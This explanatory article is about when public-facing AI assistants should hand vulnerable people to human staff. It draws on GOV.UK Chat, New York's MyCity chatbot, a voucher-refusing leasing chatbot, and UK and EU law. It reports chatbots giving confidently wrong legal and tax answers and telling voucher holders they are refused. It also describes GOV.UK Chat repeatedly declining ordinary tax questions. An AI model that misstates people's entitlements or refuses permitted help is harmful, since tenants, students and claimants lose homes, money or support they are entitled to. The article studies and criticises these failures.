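# When an AI assistant should hand vulnerable people to human staff

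## What a handover to staff is, and who may need one

Landlords, councils, colleges and government departments increasingly use AI assistants to answer questions from the public by text or voice. In a handover, the assistant passes a conversation or case to a member of staff who takes responsibility for it. An assistant that replies with a phone number has not made a handover, because nobody at the organisation knows about the case yet, so nobody can have taken responsibility for it.

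Someone who asks about bin collections or term dates rarely needs a handover. People who are ill, disabled, very young, in crisis or close to losing a home may need one, because a wrong or late answer can do them lasting damage. Others simply prefer to deal with a person. In *Chatbots are becoming a new reality for renters*, Bisaha (2026) reported for NPR on American landlords' use of chatbots and spoke to one renter who just wanted human help.

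### How an assistant produces an answer

GOV.UK Chat is a useful example because its makers have described it in unusual detail. The UK's Government Digital Service, which builds the GOV.UK website and app, opened it to all app users in May 2026. The agency's launch announcement, *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026), called it the biggest change in how people use government content since the website began in 2012.

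The text comes from a large language model, software trained to write using a vast body of existing text. According to Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the model first classifies the message, for example as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that published guidance can answer. If guidance can answer the question, the system searches approved pages by meaning, not exact wording, and picks out the most relevant sections. The model then writes an answer using only those sections and cites them, giving a partial answer if they don't cover the whole question. One safety filter blocks inappropriate questions before the model writes anything, and another checks the finished answer before the user sees it.

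None of these steps involves the person's own file. *GOV.UK Chat*, the official record of the system from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), also describes a privacy check that, as of October 2025, rejects any message containing a phone number, email address or card number and tells the user so. This is sensible for privacy, but it means that a frightened person who types "please ring me" and a number gets a refusal.

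Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the accuracy of the system's answers had risen from 76% at the first measurement to 90% by March 2026, and that it answered 88% of the questions within its scope. Those figures suggest that about twelve in every hundred such questions get no answer and about nine get one with something wrong or missing. The marking was strict, and many of the failures were answers that dealt with only part of the question. Some users wanted an adviser who could see their personal information. The service could not yet offer that, though its makers are working towards passing people to departments' own support staff within the same chat. Members of the public even used the comments under the blog post to ask about their own council tax and identity checks.

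### Who sees an error first

Staff do not read GOV.UK Chat's answers before users receive them. What DSIT describes under the heading "human review" is the user checking the linked pages, which is hard for someone who reads poorly or is panicking. An organisation that wants staff involved can choose from three broad arrangements.

In draft review, staff check each AI answer before anyone uses it, so they are the first to see an error. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a mathematics trial of this approach with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools. In the AI sessions, a tutor could approve, edit or replace every message that Google's tutoring model drafted. Tutors passed 76.4% of the drafts with no change or a change of one or two characters, usually involving an emoji. When they later went back over the drafts they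 had changed, they found five factual errors, out of 3,617 drafts in total. This count may leave out errors that tutors missed during the sessions. Nearly two thirds of their edits concerned pace or tone, often because a pupil was losing patience.

Live supervision means that the assistant talks to the person while staff watch and can take over, so the person and the supervisor see an error at the same moment. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients of a Boston clinic typed to a Google system before an urgent-care appointment while a physician followed each chat on a shared screen. The physicians could stop a chat for risk of harm to anyone, serious distress over the AI, potential clinical harm or a request from the patient. They never had to stop one, but they spoke up three times, once to correct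 the system for placing a patient's past surgery in the future. The study excluded mental health complaints, so the absence of stops is weak evidence about people in crisis. Having one physician per conversation is also expensive.

Under the third arrangement, the assistant answers alone and hands over some cases. The person is the first to see an error, and nobody else may ever see it. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) examines a version at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, where some chats reached a human worker because an algorithm had detected frustration and others because a worker chose to step in. Staff hours limit this arrangement. Government Digital Service's *Ringing in success with the GOV.UK One Login contact centre* (2024) described a web chat that ran day and night for people having trouble with their government account. It could transfer them to a live agent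 between 8am and 8pm on weekdays, which is 60 of the week's 168 hours. Outside those hours, a person whose problem was too complex for the chat could fill in a web form and wait.

### Vulnerability as a matter of circumstances

Only the third arrangement depends on picking the right cases, and that choice is based largely on vulnerability. People are vulnerable when their circumstances, lasting or temporary, make a poor answer or a delay more likely to harm them. Additional needs, a related but separate idea, are needs for support or a different way of communicating, for example because of disability, illness, age or language. A deaf student who is happy with text chat has an additional need but may be in no danger, while a confident professional may need no special format but be vulnerable because their partner died last week.

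A list of groups, such as people over 75, disabled people and under-18s, is easy to program and audit but a poor guide to who is vulnerable. The Housing Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against social landlords in England, made this case in *Spotlight on: Attitudes, respect and rights* (January 2024). The report, subtitled "Relationship of Equals", begins with Mary, a woman in her 70s with cancer who had moved in with her mother to care for her. Her mother could be violent. The landlord mishandled Mary's report of this, and she became homeless during the pandemic, when she should have been shielding. A list would have covered her age and illness, but not the violence that drove her out or the pandemic that made losing her home far more dangerous.

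The Housing Ombudsman defines vulnerability as a "dynamic state" that arises from a resident's circumstances, characteristics and housing complaint in combination. A landlord can therefore deepen a resident's vulnerability through careless handling or reduce it with a good adjustment. The Ombudsman criticises landlords who recognise vulnerability only when a resident is covered by safeguarding law, which protects adults with care needs from abuse or neglect. That law would not usually cover a newly bereaved tenant or one terrified about fire safety.

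The same report's summary gives 68% as the share of residents whose landlord had not made reasonable adjustments when asked. (A reasonable adjustment is a change an organisation makes so that a disabled person is not at a disadvantage.) That percentage covers only the residents who considered themselves disabled, who were 58% of the 1,275 who responded, so it represents roughly 500 people out of 740. They had answered an open call for evidence from a complaints body, which presumably attracted people with a grievance, and many were thinking of aids and adaptations in the home. The figure is therefore not an estimate for all tenants, but it is decent evidence that people often ask for adjustments without getting them, and a service that waits for people to ask should expect the same problem.

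The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), uses a similar definition. Its *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* (2021) describes a vulnerable customer as someone whose personal circumstances make them "especially susceptible to harm", particularly when a firm takes too little care. It treats vulnerability as a spectrum of risk with four drivers: health, life events such as bereavement, resilience to financial or emotional shocks, and capability, which includes literacy and digital skills. The FCA found that 46% of UK adults had such characteristics in February 2020, and 53% had them by October. Few organisations could send half their callers to staff, and the FCA accepts that not everyone with such a characteristic will be vulnerable.

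*Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a more detailed alternative to lists. Designers would judge the "vulnerability situation", which has four parts: the user's condition, the content of the conversation, the relationship the exchange is building, and the institutional and technical context, including whether any human oversight exists. The paper is about chatbots that speak in a caring, human-like voice, so the third part, which includes growing dependence on the chatbot, applies only loosely to a housing service. The other three apply well. For example, a tenant just out of hospital might write about a court date for rent arrears, for the third time that day, when no staff are on duty. The hospital stay might not affect the landlord's answer if there were no court date.

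Their first objection to lists is that the categories overlap. A 78-year-old who lives alone with heart failure and is grieving for a spouse matches several rules at once, and software tends to apply either the strictest rule or whichever matches first. Lists also go out of date, since someone who was fine in January may not be in March. Intake records have the same weakness. In the Boston clinic study, two patients revealed during the chat that they wanted help with something other than the complaint on their booking. One concern was related to pregnancy and the other to mental health, and both were grounds for exclusion. Labels can also stigmatise people.

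Xu and colleagues still use group membership to raise the starting level of protection, above all for children, whose main risks may never show in the conversation. They write that "groups indicate where to look; situations determine what to do." They concede that current systems cannot reliably recognise situations, so a real service will probably rely on groups and topics more than they would like.

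Xu and colleagues also differ from the Housing Ombudsman on records. They want any assessment of a user to expire along with the situation that prompted it. The Ombudsman wants landlords to record vulnerabilities, having seen too many cases in which the records were incomplete or staff ignored them. The best compromise is probably to keep a record of what the person has asked for, such as large print or a call instead of a letter, and let the assessment of their state expire.

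### Missed and needless handovers

A service will sometimes get a case wrong, whichever definition it adopts. A missed handover is a case that needed staff but stayed with the assistant. Suppose a tenant asks how to spread rent arrears over several months and mentions, halfway through, a court hearing on Thursday. The assistant gives a correct summary of payment plans, which might well pass an accuracy test. The tenant may still lose their home because nobody who could act before Thursday knew about the hearing.

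A handover is needless if the assistant could have answered safely itself. Suppose that on a Friday night a student mentions being dyslexic and asks for the closing date of the college hardship fund. The assistant has the date, which is that Sunday, but a rule sends every mention of disability to the support office, which opens on Monday. The student misses the deadline and loses the money. On Monday, staff spend time on a question that no longer matters, and someone with a more serious problem waits longer.

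*Act or Escalate?* (2026), a study of when language models pass decisions to people, describes a trade-off between errors and staff work. A system that fails to escalate its mistakes spreads them at scale, while one that always escalates saves staff no work. This trade-off leaves out the wait for staff, which can be the bigger harm for a vulnerable person.

Engineers measure missed handovers with recall, the share of cases needing staff that reached them, and needless handovers with precision, the share of handovers that were necessary. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports that both exceeded 90% for an assistant that questions distressed customers and routes them to help. If 500 of 10,000 conversations need staff, an assistant with exactly 90% on both measures would miss 50 people who needed staff and hand over 50 who did not. Its containment rate, the share of conversations that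 end without reaching staff, would be 95%, the same as if it had picked 500 people at random.

### Offering staff without imposing them

Even an accurate handover can be unwelcome. An assistant that diverts people because they are old or ill has decided for them what they can manage, and many would call that paternalistic. *Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI that supports people over long periods, gives the example of an older person who misses a dose of medicine. The person may have forgotten, be confused, be suffering side effects, or have deliberately refused it. A call to a relative might help in the first three cases but would override the person's decision in the fourth.

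The assistant can simply ask whether someone would like to speak to a member of staff, and carry on helping if they decline, without using the word "vulnerable". The FCA advises firms to avoid that label with customers, who may not want it, and to offer several channels where possible so that people have a choice. Xu and colleagues also want users to be able to dispute the system's assessment, and for the dispute to change what happens next.

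This reply seems right for most cases, including most long-term illness and disability, where treating every conversation as an emergency would be useless and insulting. It is weaker when someone is in acute danger. Xu and colleagues argue that the system should then interrupt the conversation, state the urgency plainly and give emergency routes. They also warn that a firm decision can come from someone under coercion. A tenant might turn down a call because a violent partner is reading the screen, so the service needs some safe way to ask again.

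## Deciding which kinds of question the assistant may answer

Organisations can do much of the work before any tenant or student uses the assistant. Most services get the same types of question repeatedly, and the staff who answer the phones usually know which ones go wrong. Someone has to list those types, using call notes, emails and complaints, and decide what the assistant should do with each. If nobody does, the organisation will find out which questions the assistant tries to answer only after users have asked them.

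Four routes cover nearly everything:

- Answer. The assistant replies from approved text, and the conversation can end there.
- Answer and offer staff. The assistant replies, then asks whether the person would like someone to look at their own case.
- Collect the facts and pass them on. The assistant asks for what staff will need, gives no verdict, and sends the case to a team that will reply.
- Hand over at once. The assistant stops trying to resolve the question and brings in a member of staff, giving only urgent safety information in the meantime.

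Collecting facts should have its own route because a fast answer often misses what the person wanted. In *'Active listening' for chat interfaces*, Kowalczyk describes how a UK government AI team read the logs of a system connected to all GOV.UK content and found that, when it answered straight away, it could misread the need and could not deal with several requests at once. A message with several requests should take the route of its most serious part. When the tenant asks about a payment plan and mentions Thursday's court hearing, the hearing decides the route.

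The route for each kind of question sets the minimum staff involvement. The assistant can involve staff more because of what it learns about a particular person, but it shouldn't involve them less.

### The tests that decide the route

Which questions the assistant may answer should depend first on how bad a wrong answer would be, and for whom. The person who suffers may not be the person who asked. If a landlord asks a city's chatbot about evictions and gets a wrong answer, the tenant may become homeless without having seen the conversation.

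The decision also depends on whether anyone could undo the damage from a wrong answer. Someone who puts the bins out on the wrong day can try again next week. A tenant who hands back the keys because the assistant implied they had to leave may never get that home back, and a student who withdraws from a course may have to reapply. Picturing what the person will do in the hour after reading the answer helps in judging the risk.

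A running deadline is usually a reason to hand the case to staff, and the assistant should do so immediately if only they can act before it passes. But if the person only needs to know the date, the assistant should give it, because waiting for staff could use up the remaining time. For some questions, the assistant should give the date and also hand the case to staff.

The next step is to check whether the answer depends on personal facts. A simple test is to try writing the answer without knowing who is asking. "The fund closes on 30 November" passes, but "You don't have to repay it" fails if it is true for some people and false for others.

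Staff discretion is easy to overlook because the published rule may look complete. For example, a college's rules might say that late essays get no marks, while tutors routinely give extra time to students who have been in hospital. Even if an assistant quotes the rule correctly, it misleads such a student about what would happen if they asked for extra time.

The last test is whether the answer could lead someone to give up an entitlement. If the assistant wrongly suggests that a tenant may qualify for help, the tenant loses some time and perhaps some hope when staff refuse the application. Wrongly suggesting that they don't qualify is worse, because the tenant never applies and the organisation never hears about it. Javier Ruiz Diaz of Amnesty International UK raised this worry about GOV.UK Chat in Big Issue's *Government launches new AI chatbot*, objecting to any information that "could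 dissuade people from requesting social security". The same article cites an estimate that £24 billion of benefits and financial support goes unclaimed in Britain each year, partly because people don't realise they might be eligible. A sensible rule is that the assistant may explain the criteria and how to apply, but may never tell someone that they don't qualify.

One bad result on any of these tests should be enough to rule out a plain answer. A points system would probably be wrong, since four harmless results could cancel out the one that matters. The assistant should hand over at once if someone's safety or home is in danger, or if there is a deadline within days that only staff can do something about. If the answer depends on personal facts or discretion, the assistant should usually collect the facts. If the general answer is sound but people could be worse off if they misapplied it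 to themselves, the assistant can answer and offer to put them in touch with staff.

The table applies the tests to ten questions. Another landlord or college might reasonably move some of them by one route.

| Who asks | Question | What decides the route | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant | Which day do you collect the bins? | A mistake costs a week's wait, and the whole street has the same day | Answer |
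| Would-be tenant | Do you accept housing vouchers? | A wrong "no" makes the person give up on a home | Answer from text that a lawyer has checked, and offer staff |
| Tenant | My heating has stopped working. | The urgency depends on who lives there and how cold it is | Collect the facts and pass them on |
| Tenant | Can I pay my arrears in instalments? | Staff have discretion, and a realistic amount depends on income | Collect the facts and pass them on |
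| Tenant | Someone has changed my locks and I can't get in. | The person may have nowhere to sleep tonight | Hand over at once |
| Student | When does the hardship fund close? | A deadline is running, but the date is public and the same for everyone | Answer |
| Student | Would I get anything from the hardship fund? | A wrong "no" stops the student applying | Answer with the criteria, and offer staff |
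| Student | Can I have another week for my essay? | Tutors have discretion | Collect the facts and pass them on |
| Student | If I leave my course now, what happens to my loan? | Leaving is hard to undo, and the answer depends on dates and funding | Collect the facts, pass them on, and suggest waiting for the reply before withdrawing |
| Student | I'm not safe at home tonight. | Delay could cost a life | Hand over at once |

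The two hardship fund questions are routed differently, so the rules on what the assistant may answer have to be set by kind of question. A list of topics ("hardship fund: yes, arrears: no") would be too coarse.

Sorting questions this cautiously takes up staff time. The UK government's press release for the launch of GOV.UK Chat, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* (2026), cited research suggesting that the tool could answer up to half of callers' questions. Even on that optimistic estimate, at least half would have to be handled another way, and a landlord's share could easily be different. Staff make mistakes too, so sending them a question doesn't guarantee a right answer. It is probably best to start with strict rules and relax them for each type of question once the assistant has a good record on it.

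### MyCity: a chatbot with no such sorting

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners with city rules. It ran on Microsoft's AI service and drew on more than 2,000 pages of the city's business website. Because landlords are business owners, its users included people deciding whether to accept or evict tenants.

In March 2024 The Markup, an investigative news site, reported that its journalists had asked the chatbot whether buildings had to accept Section 8 vouchers, a federal subsidy that helps people on low incomes pay rent to private landlords. The chatbot answered no, but the city bans landlords from rejecting tenants over their source of income, with a minor exception for small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives. *Businesses are being told to break the law*, HackerNoon's reprint of the investigation, also covers tests by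 Rosalind Black, housing director of the legal charity Legal Services NYC. She got replies that locking out a tenant was legal and that no limits applied to residential rents.

Readers then tried the chatbot. A tenants' lawyer asked whether New Yorkers could withhold rent if their landlord didn't make repairs, and it answered no without qualification. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*, its reporters asked the same question twice, in the same words, and got replies drastically different from the one the lawyer received.

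The tests would have stopped the assistant from answering any of these questions directly. A wrong reply about vouchers can leave someone else without a home. Locking a tenant out does harm that nobody can fully reverse. A tenant who withholds rent or puts up with a broken boiler on bad advice takes a risk that depends on the facts of their case.

The city kept the chatbot online anyway. Mayor Eric Adams admitted that it was "wrong in some areas" but argued that letting users find the problems was part of developing new technology (Offenhartz, 2024, *New York City's AI chatbot*, Associated Press). His chief adviser compared it to the early days of MapQuest, the online map service. TechRadar's *A New York business chatbot is sending out some particularly bad information* quotes a spokesperson for the city's technology office, who pointed out that the site labelled the tool a pilot for business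 questions only, with instructions to double-check its answers.

Learning from use has some merit, since no team can foresee every question, but that doesn't justify learning on questions about lock-outs when the same team could have learned on questions about trash collection. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called the city's approach "reckless and irresponsible". Other cities took more care over inputs. Los Angeles's chief information officer told Offenhartz that the city closely curated the content its chatbots used and that the chatbots did not rely on large language models.

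The city's main remedy was a stronger disclaimer telling users not to treat the replies as legal or professional advice. The chatbot answered yes when The Markup asked whether it was suitable for professional business advice.

City staff improved some answers and appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would take. In March 2025, they widened it again by adding content from 311, the city's general information service. The new content covered childcare and cash assistance, which people in difficulty are far more likely to ask about than business licences.

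The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the city's chatbot could respond differently to the same question when it was repeated or slightly reworded. Asked about business trash disposal, the chatbot first replied that it had no information because its knowledge covered only city government topics, then gave a detailed answer when auditors repeated the question. A query about a summer camp "for kid 5 year old" got nothing useful, while "for 5 year old kid" worked. Typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the outcome. The auditors warned that this might most affect people with learning disabilities or with English as a second language. The technology office's own review of 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered found that it had failed to answer 23.

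The technology office told the auditors that the chatbot was over 95% accurate, a figure it got by dividing by the number of prompts with a recorded exchange. The New York City Comptroller divided by the number of questions people asked and got between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. Fifty of the 70 people who left a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in July and August gave a thumbs-down, but this was a small, self-selected group compared with the more than 2,200 questions asked. The office had no plans to move the chatbot out of testing.

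The city shut down the chatbot for reasons of money as much as safety. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, facing a $12 billion budget gap, called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to an update to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The reporters, lawyers and auditors who tested it showed that its answers were dangerous, but they did not trace a tenant who lost a home because of one. Such a tenant would have been very hard to find, because the landlord would have been the one using the chatbot.

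### Harbor Group and PERQ: a wrong policy carried out consistently

Elizabeth Richardson wanted to rent a flat in Wheeling, Illinois, with a Section 8 voucher. Harbor Group, which managed the building, had a chatbot from a firm called PERQ acting as a leasing agent on its website. According to Richardson's complaint, the chatbot replied that the company would not accept her voucher.

Richardson went to Open Communities, a fair housing charity near Chicago, which spent months checking replies to voucher holders at more than 100 properties. The Daily Northwestern's *Illinois housing management companies to settle with Open Communities* (2024) quotes the wording the charity found, "no Housing Choice Voucher/No Section 8 Policy". She and the charity sued in federal court in September 2023, alleging that the companies had used a preprogrammed assistant to detect voucher holders and tell them about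 a blanket ban. Open Communities' *Fair Housing Lawsuit Challenges Discriminatory AI Tools Used by Local Housing Provider* (2023) put the African American share of voucher holders at 78% in Illinois and 85% in the Chicago area, so the charity argued that a ban on vouchers had a racially discriminatory effect.

The parties settled in January 2024. Evanston Now, a local news site, reported the main terms:

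- Harbor Group agreed not to refuse voucher holders solely because of their source of income, and to report its voucher applications and denials in eight states to Open Communities for two years.
- PERQ agreed not to supply any client with chatbot replies that break the federal Fair Housing Act by automatically denying housing to voucher holders.
- Open Communities would help both companies write new replies about vouchers and other income support.

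The charity would also train Harbor Group's employees. Open Communities (2024) confirmed that the financial terms were confidential. The defendants admitted no wrongdoing, and no court ruled on the allegations. They said they had settled only to avoid the cost of further litigation.

If the allegations were right, Harbor Group's chatbot failed in a different way from MyCity. A tester who asked MyCity the same question several times could catch it giving different answers. Harbor Group's chatbot would have passed that test, because it gave the reply that someone had chosen for it. A confidence score would not have helped either. It estimates how likely an answer is to be right, and on most systems "right" means matching the approved material. Here the approved material was the problem, so the refusal would always have passed even a very strict threshold (the score below which the assistant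 hands a case over).

Handing the case to staff might not have helped if they had been working to the same policy. The entitlement test could have caught the problem, as long as the person applying it checked whether the organisation could lawfully give the reply as worded. Anyone sorting questions before launch should treat every flat refusal in the approved text as suspect until someone who knows the law has read it. The terms on PERQ also matter here, because a supplier with many clients can repeat one bad reply across all of them, and a landlord that buys a ready-made assistant also gets whatever sorting the supplier has done.

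### GOV.UK Chat: limiting what the assistant attempts

Government Digital Service limited the scope of GOV.UK Chat much more deliberately. The system's question router classifies each message by having a language model choose from a fixed set of response strategies. The router has three jobs: helping people ask clearer questions, keeping the system from answering harmful or irrelevant ones, and offering a constructive way forward when the system can't do what someone asks, such as give advice.

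The router still relies on a model to classify each message, so it can misclassify one. The developers test it with correctly labelled sample questions, as DSIT explains in the official record. Because the guidance runs to many thousands of pages, every improvement has to work across the whole site, and the developers can't make fixes aimed at particular queries. Most landlords and colleges don't have this constraint. A landlord with sixty types of question can decide on each one by hand.

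The 90% accuracy and 88% answer rate both come from the pilots. Government Digital Service links the answer rate to a change in how the system handled vague questions. In the web pilot, some people got no answer because of how they had phrased their questions, so the team had the system ask a clarifying question first. The later pilot, in the app, involved 641 people who joined through Apple's system for testing unreleased apps, and the team reviewed answers to 1,338 of their in-scope questions. Volunteers for an iPhone app test are unlikely to include many of the people who struggle most with digital services.

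GOV.UK Chat still doesn't appear to offer the transfer to an adviser that some pilot users wanted. At the official launch in May 2026, the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) listed better support for people who need to contact departments as something to explore. In August, the agency's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) described a tool for quick answers based only on published guidance. Of the four routes, GOV.UK Chat can answer, fully or partly, and decline, but it can't collect the facts and pass them on, or hand the person over.

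An assistant that refuses to give advice can leave people who need it without help. A writer for the consumer organisation Which? asked how to reduce inheritance tax on an estate and got replies such as "I cannot give advice" and "I can't answer that". On a third attempt, the writer got a message that the response hadn't met the service's content guidelines and a suggestion to rephrase the question, but rephrasing didn't work either. Someone planning their estate can pay an accountant, but someone told by letter to repay a benefit may have an equally personal question and no adviser they can hire.

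The GOV.UK chatbot can be wrong on the questions it does answer. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) tested it on common tax questions in May 2026 and reported results in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). When asked whether someone with £5,000 of bank interest had to fill in a tax return, the chatbot gave the correct threshold of £10,000 and mentioned other factors that might apply. LITRG found this answer comprehensive and useful. But the chatbot also said that no capital gains tax would arise on a house given to a sister. This is not generally true, because tax law usually treats a gift as a sale at market value, so tax may be due.

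LITRG's third question was whether a pensioner on £33,000 had to repay the winter fuel payment. The reply began with a confident no. Repayment actually depends on total taxable income, with a threshold of £35,000, so a pensioner with another £3,000 from savings or a part-time job could have to repay it. The reply went on to suggest checking and linked to the right guidance, but LITRG feared that people would stop reading after the first line.

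The sorting tests would have separated these questions quite well. The bank interest question depends on a published threshold that is the same for everyone. Giving away a house is hard to undo, and the tax depends on the circumstances. The heating payment question depends on an income figure that the person hadn't given, so the assistant should have asked about other income before giving any verdict. GOV.UK Chat can ask clarifying questions when a message is ambiguous, but this message was clear and only lacked the income figure.

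LITRG said its tests suggested lower accuracy than the official 90%, but acknowledged that its sample was much smaller and covered only tax. Both findings can be true. Suppose an assistant answers 92% of 950 questions on easy subjects correctly, and 52% of 50 questions on a harder subject. Its overall accuracy is 90%, yet it is wrong almost half the time on the subject where people most need help. Tax may be one of the harder subjects. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) notes that the system uses general guidance and leaves out the manuals of HMRC, the UK tax authority. Anyone deciding which questions the assistant may answer therefore needs accuracy figures for each type of question rather than a published average.

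Which? explains that people who act on a chatbot's wrong answer about tax still owe the tax and may face a penalty. HMRC can be bound by its own incorrect advice in narrow circumstances, but Which? thinks a chatbot user is unlikely to benefit, because the app keeps telling people to check the official pages. A disclaimer that protects the organisation may therefore leave the person worse off than if a phone adviser had made the same mistake. For each kind of question, an organisation could ask whether it would stand by the assistant's answer if someone relied on it. If it wouldn't, the question should go to staff.

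Other governments have also begun by offering only information. Singapore's agencies said their new chatbot does not replace helplines or officers, according to CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026). America.gov, the US government's AI portal, opened in September 2026 with information only, but Oberoi (2026), in *The US government now has an AI chatbot*, reports plans to add forms, applications and renewals from 2027. Once an assistant can submit forms, a mistake can result in a false statement in someone's name or a renewal that never goes through. Questions that were safe for the assistant to answer may then need to be handled differently, so the organisation has to sort them again whenever it lets the assistant do something new.

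## What the law already requires

The law already decides some of an organisation's routes to human staff. Few laws mention handovers from AI assistants, and the duties come mostly from older laws on personal data, disability and consumer contracts. The EU has added an AI statute, and Spain has added a law on customer service. Some sectors have extra rules. For example, Awaab's Law sets deadlines for social landlords in England to deal with dangerous homes, and colleges follow safeguarding and privacy rules.

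### Decisions made by machine

Data protection law treats giving someone information differently from making a decision about them. A college's AI assistant gives a student information when it says "The hardship fund closes on Sunday", but it makes a decision when it says "You don't qualify, so I've closed your application". If no member of staff had a real part in that decision, the student probably has a right to make the college reconsider it.

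In the UK, that right comes from Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, the country's version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* inserted them, and they took full effect on 5 February 2026. They apply to a decision about a person that uses personal data and meets two conditions:

- It has a legal effect on the person, or a similarly significant one.
- There is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

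The organisation must then tell the person about the decision, let them give their side, let them contest it, and have a human look at it if they ask.

Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked* explains that the older UK text largely prohibited such decisions. Parliament has therefore replaced a near-ban with permission plus safeguards, but something close to the ban survives for sensitive data, which includes anything about health. An organisation may not let a machine alone take a significant decision based even partly on such data unless the person explicitly consents, or the decision serves a substantial public interest and either is necessary for a contract or has a basis in law. These limits often apply to vulnerable people, because the facts that make someone vulnerable are often facts about their health. A college that wanted its assistant to refuse requests for disability support would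 have to meet one of those conditions every time, so having a person decide is much simpler.

Deciding whether staff or an AI assistant should handle someone's case can itself be a regulated decision. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), until recently the UK's data protection regulator, set out three questions in draft guidance: whether a system is making a decision about a person, whether the decision is significant, and whether it is solely automated. In one example from the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), a hospital system sorts incoming patients by urgency using their symptoms, history and demographic details. If no one is meaningfully involved, the hospital is making automated decisions and must give patients the safeguards that apply to them. A landlord's assistant that ranks repair reports by what tenants say about their age and health does much the same thing. Ranking a broken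 boiler as routine could seriously affect a household with a newborn baby. The hospital example doesn't establish that the rules cover housing repairs, but a cautious designer would assume that they do. The ICO also accepts that the same processing can affect children significantly without affecting adults at all.

An assistant like GOV.UK Chat, which never opens the person's file, probably does not make decisions in this sense. This changes once the assistant can accept, refuse, rank or close something.

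Adding a member of staff takes a decision outside these rules only if that person takes a real part in making it. The ICO found that many employers described their recruitment tools as supporting human decisions, although there was often no meaningful human involvement, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. A housing officer who clicks "approve" on eighty recommendations an hour is not meaningfully involved either.

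The regulator distinguishes this involvement, which happens during the decision, from the intervention a person can request afterwards. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) says the reviewer should have the authority to change the outcome, suitable training, and access to all the data the system used as well as any new evidence from the person. The organisation should record how the review went. Spot checks by managers don't count as intervention, because the person has to be able to start the review. The organisation must act without undue delay and within one month, or three if the request is complex. This deadline is a poor guide to how fast a handover should be, since a review at the end of the month would come too late for a tenant with a court hearing on Thursday.

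Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, points out that the safeguards stop applying once a person is meaningfully involved, even if AI materially influences the result. If an officer decides a tenant's case after seeing an AI recommendation, that tenant may therefore have fewer data protection rights than one whom a machine refused outright. Public bodies still have a common law duty to take reasonable steps to find out the relevant facts before deciding, known as the Tameside duty after a 1976 case about schools there. An officer who relies on the assistant's two-line summary may not have met this duty.

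All this guidance is still a draft, dated 31 March 2026. The consultation has closed, and the ICO's *Technology* page gives "Winter 2026" for the final version. Until then the previous version stays available, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), although it predates the new Articles. The Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September, with the same powers, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). It is preparing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. It also gave firms until 20 November to send evidence about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks as well as answering questions. Rijo (2026), *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, lists logging and legal responsibility among the themes. Firms should not expect leniency for agents,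 as the regulator's Richard Nevinson said in Stan (2026), *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance."

The EU still has the stricter default. Article 22 of its GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. The contract and consent exceptions carry a right to human intervention, and a law that authorises such decisions must include suitable safeguards. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, an assistant's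 "low priority" label could itself be an automated decision if staff nearly always follow it.

The US has no general federal equivalent. California comes closest, with regulations covering technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in significant decisions, including those about housing and education. Businesses already using such technology must comply from 1 January 2027. A business must usually let people opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the result. The regulations apply to larger for-profit businesses, so they don't cover a public college or city housing department.

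### Disability law and the chatbot as the only channel

The Equality Act 2010, which applies in England, Wales and Scotland, requires providers of services to the public to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people. This duty is anticipatory, so providers must think about disabled people in general before any particular person asks for an adjustment. Colleges and universities have a similar duty towards their students.

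The duty applies when a "provision, criterion or practice" puts disabled people at a substantial disadvantage. "All enquiries go through the chat window" is such a practice. It shuts out some people who have lost language after a stroke, some with learning disabilities, and some whose screen readers don't work with the chat. The obvious adjustment is to offer another way to make contact, such as a staffed phone line or a counter. An organisation that offers none has probably discriminated even if every answer its assistant gives is correct, and it can't defend itself by saying that nobody complained.

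What is reasonable depends on the cost and the organisation's size, so a small charity might meet the duty with a voicemail that someone checks twice a day. The duty is not a reason to avoid having an assistant, because many deaf people, and people who find phone calls unbearable, are better off with text chat. Offering only a phone line would fail them in the same way.

Landlords generally have to make adjustments connected with a home that someone already rents only after the tenant, or somebody on their behalf, asks, but a council's homelessness service has to plan adjustments ahead. Councils and other public bodies must also have "due regard" to equality when they design a service, and they can't leave that to the supplier. In *Bridges*, a 2020 case about live facial recognition, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty because it had never taken reasonable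 steps to check whether the software was biased.

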